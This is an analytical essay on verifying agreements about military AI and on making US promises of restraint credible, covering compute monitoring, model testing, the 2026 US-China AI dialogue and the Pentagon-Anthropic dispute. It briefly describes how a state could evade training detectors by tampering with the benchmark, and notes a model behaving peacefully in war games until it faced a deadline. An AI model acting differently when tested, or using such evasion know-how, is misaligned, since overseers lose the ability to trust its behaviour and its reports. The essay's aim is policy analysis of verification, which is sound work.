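Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspection would have prevented, but the documents they cite show that officials on several sides worried about this problem.

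One suggestion is that a neutral inspector could ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets by reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections to spy gives them good reason for doubt. Better sensors would also help, since they would let states check from a distance without asking for access.

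### Telling military technology from civilian technology

Nearly every military technology has civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some of these technologies. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain why states can limit some and not others. The first is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. If this is hard, inspectors need more access. The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. If it is widely used in both, access to one site can expose secrets about many other things.

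| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | How widely states use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Hard without access, because the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material | Narrowly | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical | Hard | Narrowly in armed forces, widely in industry | Ban with inspections, which industry wanted to limit to protect trade secrets |
| Cyber | Hard | Widely | No arms control treaty |
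| AI | Hard, because the purpose lies inside the software | Increasingly widely | Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail |

Inspectors can learn a great deal about a country's enrichment plant without learning much about its tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why so many states let them in. AI is more like cyber weapons, which are harder to inspect without exposing other capabilities. An inspector might have to see a system's inner workings to know what it was for, and the same software might run in a dozen other systems.

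Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". They examined 24 technologies, some in more than one period, and found five cases in the dead zone, including drones since 2006. Of those five, only biological weapons led to an agreement, and it has no inspectors.

AI was not among the 24 technologies surveyed, because the survey left out those that only improve other weapons. The forecast about AI is therefore an extrapolation. It also treats AI as one thing, although some uses are much narrower than others. Software in a nuclear command centre, for instance, has few civilian equivalents, but it is still hard to inspect because inspectors could learn other secrets there.

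A technology can also leave the dead zone or avoid it. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, with inspections because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in underground silos and Soviet space rockets had become larger and quite different from them, so the SALT I agreement needed no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change mainly to these differences in design, while Coe and Vaynman emphasise better satellites. Both explanations leave some room for progress on AI, either through better sensors or through military systems built to look different from civilian ones.

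Where neither is possible, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states restrict behaviour instead of capabilities. Others can often see what a weapon does even when they cannot see how it works. However, they can respond only after the harm is done.

### How inspectors told two missiles apart

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides agreed on narrower checks, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

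Inspectors had a similar problem at Soviet missile bases. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25. Both travelled in sealed canisters on mobile launchers, so American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the missiles gave off different patterns of neutrons.

FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types of missile at Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. On later visits, inspectors measured each canister only from the outside and compared the result with the 1989 readings. The missile passed if the difference was no more than 50 percent; otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and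 have it opened, in case something had caused a false reading.

This was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons, according to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories. American inspectors in Russia later used newer neutron detectors under New START to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear (*New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*, 2018).

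The neutron test worked because the number of warheads was physical and militarily important, and a detector could measure it without revealing much about their design. Software has no such feature. A drone that waits for a human's approval and one that does not can have the same airframe, camera, chip and warhead, and emit the same heat and radio signals until they attack. An inspector who reads the code will learn how the drone finds its targets, which is what an enemy needs to know to deceive it. The army can also install different code after the inspector leaves.

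A model's file has a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could use it to confirm that a model was the one they had seen before, but not to learn what the model does. Researchers are trying to determine a model's purposes from its internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

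### What inspectors could check for AI

| What to check | Maturity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large chip clusters | Satellites can already find them | Small or deliberately hidden sites |
| Training runs at declared sites | Promising laboratory tests | Falsified benchmarks, and no view of secret sites |
| Models submitted for testing | Ordinary tests exist, but secure joint testing does not | The army may use a different model |
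| Logs of human decisions | Easy to keep, untested between rivals | The state being checked writes them |
| Visible features of weapons | Long used for large weapons | An update can change what a weapon does |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the fullest plan for combining such checks. States would use security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. They would also use whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying. Each method should eventually provide evidence independently of the others, so a state that cheated would have to defeat all six. But nobody has yet built many of the technical methods or tested them properly against attack, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade them until much more research is done. The human methods are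 available now, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

The size of an AI data centre largely determines whether anyone can find it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such sites need conspicuous cooling equipment, but a site a tenth as large can use the same sort of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

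At typical efficiency, a site of 10,000 H100s could still perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about ten months. According to Kaplan's December 2026 article, training most of that year's Claude models took fewer operations than that. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Sales records offer another way to look for missing chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million untraced. They consider new chips easier to trace because so few factories make them.

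Finding a computing cluster does not show what an army uses it for, and many military uses of AI do not need one. Baker and colleagues designed their plan for projects that use thousands of chips for months. A trained model that recommends targets may need only a few chips to run.

**Training runs.** A state might declare that a data centre runs existing models but does not train new ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software has recognised training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but in settings where nobody was trying to hide it. A state might try hard to hide it, and Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a state could spend billions of dollars on evading the checks.

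Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that resembles the neutron check. He clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. A detector trained to recognize permitted work and flag anything else caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five different ways. It also caught all 188 short episodes he hid among permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds. An inspector using this method would not need to see the model or its data.

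These results are impressive for one chip and a very small model. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, although inspectors could ignore alarms that did not come from many chips at once. A more serious weakness is the benchmark, the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson included 90 seconds of training in those recordings, the detector missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the chip closely while they recorded the benchmark. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an opponent who studies it and adapts, as a hostile government would.

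Other proposals are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record all data passing between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors could later compare the record with what the owner had declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers reviewing training methods and data, but says this cannot reveal work in secret data centres.

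None of this would distinguish military from civilian AI. A chip may draw much the same current whether the model it runs is used to plan ambulance routes or air strikes.

States could let inspectors test a model before an army uses it, for example to see whether it recommends nuclear threats in a simulated crisis. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides would guard, so that the tests could run without either side stealing the model. Nobody has built one for this purpose.

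Inspectors would then have to confirm that the army was using the model it had submitted. A digital fingerprint would help only if they could check it on the army's own machines. They would also have to trust that the tests were realistic, because a model's behavior can change with the conditions. In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 looked peaceful until it faced a deadline. Armies would be least willing to allow the most informative tests, because thorough testing would show a rival how the model fails.

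An army could log who approved each attack, what the software had recommended and how long the person took to decide. These logs would be cheap to keep and useful for the army's own discipline. But a record that an officer pressed "approve" after 20 seconds does not show whether the officer thought about the attack. The state under suspicion also controls the records, and could run a second system that keeps none. Accurate logs would reveal a lot to rivals, including how quickly the army chooses targets and which intelligence it trusts.

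Sealed logs would reduce that exposure. Each side could give the other a digital fingerprint of its records every day while keeping the records secret. After an incident, such as a drone attack across a border, a state could release the records for the relevant hour, and the other side could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed them since. This would not catch a state that falsified its records when it made them. Interviews and whistleblowers might, since the officers on duty would know whether anyone ever rejected the software's advice.

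**Features of weapons.** Inspectors can count large uncrewed ships and aircraft much as they count crewed ones, but nobody could count the millions of small drones that Ukraine produces in a year. Inspectors can also learn a little about how a weapon is controlled by examining it. If a drone has no radio receiver or cable, nobody can direct it after launch. But a drone with a radio may still choose its own targets, so the presence of a radio does not prove that a person chooses them.

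It is easier to observe where a weapon goes than to check how its software works. Radar and satellites can often show whether a large uncrewed vessel has entered a zone that two navies agreed to keep clear, without either navy having to reveal any code.

### Which promises outsiders could check

Commitments with visible results are the easiest to verify. A government will notice if its rival stops answering a hotline, fails to give notice of an exercise or sends an uncrewed ship into a forbidden zone. States could also check limits on the number of large uncrewed ships and on very large data centres, if they accept some risk of hidden sites.

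States could only partly check compliance with a limit on training, a ban on transferring chips or a promise to test models before use. These checks would work best at sites that a state had declared. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could also be only partly checked. Wreckage, witnesses and captured drones might reveal a violation after an attack, but there would be little to see while the weapons were in storage.

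Promises about human control rest almost entirely on trust. Outsiders cannot see whether a president's briefing came from software, whether an officer really considered a target, or whether a drone's next update will remove the need for approval. This may be tolerable for nuclear launch, because a leader gains so little by handing the decision to a machine that even a small chance of exposure could outweigh the benefit. The problem is harder with drones, because an army losing most of them to jamming could gain a great deal from one secret update, and its enemy would probably discover the change only in battle.

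## Whether rivals would trust a promise of restraint

When nobody can inspect for a breach, a rival has to guess whether the state that made a promise will want to break it. The largest promise proposed so far concerns a decisive strategic advantage gained through AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the United States could commit, before gaining such an advantage, not to use it to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling".

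The case for a promise of restraint does not depend on AI making a decisive military advantage possible. To gain one, the leading state would need several technical breakthroughs at once to reduce the damage from retaliation to a level it could accept. But a rival that thought the United States was close might start a war to prevent it, even if the rival was wrong. The promise is therefore meant to benefit the United States, since a war with another major power would be very damaging even if the United States won.

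One objection is that American companies, not the government, build the most capable models. Patell and Guest reply that the government buys from those companies and that rivals may not believe the two are separate anyway. They cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. These military researchers treated a private firm's abilities as an extension of the American state's.

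### Five ways to back a promise

A commitment is credible if rivals expect the state to keep it. Words alone are little evidence, because a state that planned to attack would say the same thing. Political scientists distinguish four kinds of cost that a state can accept to make its words more believable. Patell and Guest apply these to AI and add a fifth method, the foreclosure guarantee, which removes the option of attacking.

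| Method | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The state pays only if it breaks the promise | A public vow that voters and allies would hold a president to | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | The state pays now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI models follow rules | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Installment cost | The state pays later, whatever it does | Years of upkeep for that research | The same |
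| Reducible cost | The state pays now and recovers the cost by keeping the promise | AI chips held in another country | The deposit may be too small |
| Foreclosure guarantee | The state makes itself unable to break the promise | Weapons that cannot fire first | Rivals cannot be sure that no other weapons exist |

An example with invented numbers shows why sunk costs fail in the game-theory model. Suppose a war would cost each side 20, and an aggressive leading state would value domination at 100. A restrained state wants only peace, so it would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would pay up to 120, because peace now also lets it dominate later. The aggressive state would match any payment the restrained one would make, so the rival would learn nothing from it. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

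Tying hands can work because a state is penalized only if it breaks its promise. If an aggressive state would gain 100 from breaking the promise, a penalty of 30 still leaves it 70 better off. A penalty of 120 would leave it 20 worse off, so it keeps the promise. With the larger penalty, the rival still cannot tell whether the state is aggressive or restrained, but it doesn't need to, because either kind would keep the promise.

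It is hard to see where a penalty of 120 would come from. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries normally punish a cheat in later dealings, but a state that dominated them would have little to fear. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei finding that the prospect of such punishment can make assurances credible. They also think a state would lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could have outgrown its rivals, but they doubt that this would be enough.

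A state could back its promise with a deposit that it would lose if it broke the promise. For example, the United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country where it has little control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit could last indefinitely, whereas a state that got its deposit back on a fixed date could wait until then to attack. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

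### Growing power and changing leaders

Two problems weaken most of these methods. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that the gains from breaking the promise grow with the power of the state that made it. A penalty of 120 is enough while domination is worth 100, but it would deter nobody if AI raised that value to 1,000. Chips that had once been a large deposit might then be trivial to replace. A good record also becomes weaker evidence, because the state earned it when other countries could still restrain that state.

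The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. Standard models of signalling assume intentions stay fixed, but a president who means to keep a promise may hand power to one who does not. If each new president had a one-in-ten chance of being willing to exploit the advantage, there would be a 27 percent chance that at least one of the next three would be willing. Holding great power might also change the aims of a leader who started with good ones. Regular diplomacy helps a little, since it gives rivals fresh evidence about whoever is in office.

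A foreclosure guarantee would solve both problems if it worked, because a state that cannot attack cannot be tempted to. In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed one version, the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its software would have to recognise aggression, and both sides would have a reason to deceive it. The owner might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, while an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A weapon that switches itself off inside a rival's airspace is simpler, because it only has to detect its location. Even then, the guarantee would work only if such weapons made up most of the arsenal.

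AI models that refuse to help with an attack would be another kind of guarantee. But developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and a model that will not design a weapon may still do research that leads to one. The model might also help build a successor that does not refuse. Developers could try to make each model pass its refusals on to the next, but this would make it harder to correct a model whose goals turned out to be bad.

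Patell and Guest describe deposits and active shields as speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. Their more practical suggestions are weaker. For example, AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and the Pentagon could tell more members of Congress about its most secret AI weapons. But measures like these could backfire by suggesting that such weapons are close.

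### Why a rival's uncertainty helps

In the hardest case, the rival is sure that the United States will gain the advantage and want to use it. Real governments are less certain, which makes weaker assurances more useful.

Suppose a rival will strike first if its expected loss from waiting is greater than its loss from a war, which is again 20. It would lose 100 if it were trampled, and it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a dominant United States would trample it. If the United States is certain to gain the advantage, the expected loss from waiting is 40, so the rival strikes. If the United States has only a 25 percent chance of gaining the advantage, the expected loss falls to 10 and the rival waits.

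| Chance that the advantage arises | Expected loss if the chance of attack is 40% | Highest chance of attack at which the rival still waits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 20% |
| 60% | 24 | 33% |
| 25% | 10 | 80% |

In the top row, the United States would have to halve the rival's estimate of how willing it is to attack, which would probably take a step as drastic as a large deposit. In the middle row, it would have to lower that estimate only from 40 percent to 33, and steady diplomacy and a few public commitments might be enough. In the bottom row, the rival would wait without any reassurance, but a good promise would still give the United States a margin of safety if the rival's other estimates rose.

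A promise of restraint may not have to be permanent. A rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does, and in late 2026 the best downloadable models were only months behind the best public ones.

The example assumes that a first strike would certainly prevent the advantage. If the strike might fail, the rival has even less reason to launch it. But the example is also too optimistic, because the first column can change quickly as AI improves, and a promise that reassures a rival this year may not do so next year. Uncertainty can also make a nervous government assume the worst, and a calculation of averages leaves this out.

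### The September agreement between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are the obvious test. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither measure would stop a state from exploiting a decisive advantage, and Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, not arms control. She notes that China also worries about AI threatening the Communist Party's rule, so the two governments may mean different things by "AI risk".

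In Patell and Guest's terms, the dialogue is mostly cheap talk, but the two sides could come to use it to negotiate costlier commitments. Each government could also use it to learn whether the other believes its assurances. An incident channel requires much less trust than a promise of restraint, because China can listen to a warning about a runaway program without believing that the United States has good intentions.

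The two governments published slightly different accounts. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by November 2026", and of a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council wrote "AI" throughout and said the next exchange would take place "in November". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use the term.

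The difference in wording is probably harmless, because President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but it could cause an argument if an incident involved ordinary software. The accounts also differ in emphasis. In its summary of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, China said that AI "must be kept under human control", language close to the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons. The American text's passage on AI covered exchanging views and reporting incidents.

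China's commerce ministry counted the AI talks that preceded Xi's visit as the first round. It said officials had held them under the two countries' arrangements for trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for the United States. In earlier AI talks, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and treated AI as a matter of national security, while China saw the talks more as a way to stabilise relations, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

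Even the choice of delegates has caused trouble. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Trade officials may be better at keeping the talks going, since both governments want trade to continue. But they do not command drones or warning systems, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks.

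### What counts as an incident

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz reported in September that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models.

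That description fits some cases better than others. If an American company found criminals using its model to attack Chinese hospitals, the incident would clearly involve an American model. A navy drone that drifted towards a Chinese destroyer might be running a small program that nobody would call a model in this sense. A false missile warning would be the most dangerous case, and the one either military would be most reluctant to describe.

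The drone might instead come under a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, which the governments also agreed to sign, according to China's foreign ministry. The ministry's one-page statement gave few details (ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026)). If both channels come into use, an officer with a few minutes to report a stray drone should not have to work out which one applies.

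American and Chinese experts have suggested ways to fill some of these gaps. Their joint proposals, published by Brookings, include a common classification of AI failures and incidents, an agreed definition of dangerous military actions that use AI, and notice of military exercises involving AI. The common classification would be the most useful to adopt first. If it included examples, a duty officer could use it to recognise an incident, and a government that failed to report one would find it harder to claim that it had not known it should.

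Someone would also have to act on the message. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". It also notes that American leadership changes every four years, which is a practical version of the type shift problem.

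### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November and discussed AI, so an exchange took place by the deadline. It is less clear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

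The main reported result was the understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent announced in an American television interview after he got home. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi in more general terms, calling for closer communication to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control".

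Xi's version of the understanding covers all AI but requires nothing specific, while Bessent's, as Reuters reported it, covers only military decisions. Without a shared text, neither government can easily accuse the other of breaking its word. This makes the understanding a poor way for leaders to commit themselves, because they suffer consequences for breaking a promise only if other people know what the promise was.

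That same week, the United States gave China a reason to worry about the balance of power. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding, but he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the chip restrictions as one of several threats to the improvement in relations.

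In the earlier calculation, the two policies have opposite effects on China's expected loss. A promise of human control may reduce it slightly by lowering China's estimate of how willing the United States is to attack, though an attack can be fully under human control. Chip restrictions that work increase it by making an American advantage more likely. If they raised that likelihood from 25 to 60 percent, China's expected loss would rise from 10 to 24, which is more than it would lose by going to war, and only a further promise would bring it down again. The figures are invented, but there is little doubt about the direction of the effect. A government that wants to stay far ahead needs to offer more reassurance than one that accepts a rough balance.

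The restrictions may still be right if Chinese models are as dangerous as Bessent says. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least put the understanding in writing.

### American law as a way to tie hands

In theory, domestic law is a good way for a democracy to make its promises believable. A US president can abandon a spoken promise in an afternoon, but repealing a law takes votes in Congress and a public argument. The American rules on military AI do little to make US promises believable.

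The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person has to approve each attack. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review of a new weapon when the military need is urgent. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken the policy quietly, but the Pentagon does not need permission to change it.

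Patell and Guest suggest adding a promise of restraint to the directive. The directive would not cover some weapons that AI helps to invent, since a new kind of missile need not be autonomous. Even so, an amendment would be a public signal. They warn that China might read it as a sign that the United States had discovered something new.

Congress has so far done more to order studies of military AI than to restrict its use. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose tasks include proposing "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails" against the misuse of advanced AI. The committee could recommend a rule against first strikes that rely on AI, but it is not required to. The AI Guardrails Act, a bill Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would set firmer limits by barring the Pentagon from using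 autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Passing the bill would send a much stronger signal to rivals than introducing it, because it has no legal force until it becomes law.

The law on going to war matters more than rules about drones for a promise not to trample a rival. US presidents have often used limited force without asking Congress first. They then have 48 hours to report it and, unless Congress approves, 60 days to stop. An attack with AI-designed weapons might be over before the first deadline. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before any "significant armed conflict", but defined this as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that a fast attack by machines could fail both parts of that definition. For covert operations, a president can limit notice to eight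 congressional leaders. A duty to consult Congress before any first strike, whatever the weapon, would be more useful than another rule about drones.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Companies can also set limits. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million. Anthropic did not want the armed forces to use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted that it be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said it had no plans for either use, and that a contractor should not decide how the armed forces operate.

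On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of defence contracts. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

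Whatever the final outcome, Beijing has little reason to treat a company's limits as a check on the American government. The government could change suppliers, or train its own model if every supplier refused. Chinese researchers who regarded AlphaGo as an instrument of American power will not have been reassured when the government punished a company for saying no. They could reasonably take this as evidence about the government's intentions. However, the Pentagon's argument was about who sets the limits, and it did not announce a plan to remove people from decisions to kill.

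The dispute also made the limits public, brought them before judges and led members of Congress to propose writing them into law, all of which supporters of restraint should welcome. An American official who now wanted to deploy a fully autonomous weapon would expect questions that nobody was asking a year earlier. This ties the government's hands slightly, although an aggressive government would lose far less by breaking the limits than it could gain from a decisive advantage.

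China's system has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Xi has no term limit and could rule until he dies or loses power, so his promises are less exposed to a change of leader. But few people or institutions inside China could punish him for breaking one, and no Chinese company is likely to fight the army in public. American officials therefore have to judge Chinese promises mainly by conduct, starting with whether anyone answers when they first use the incident channel.
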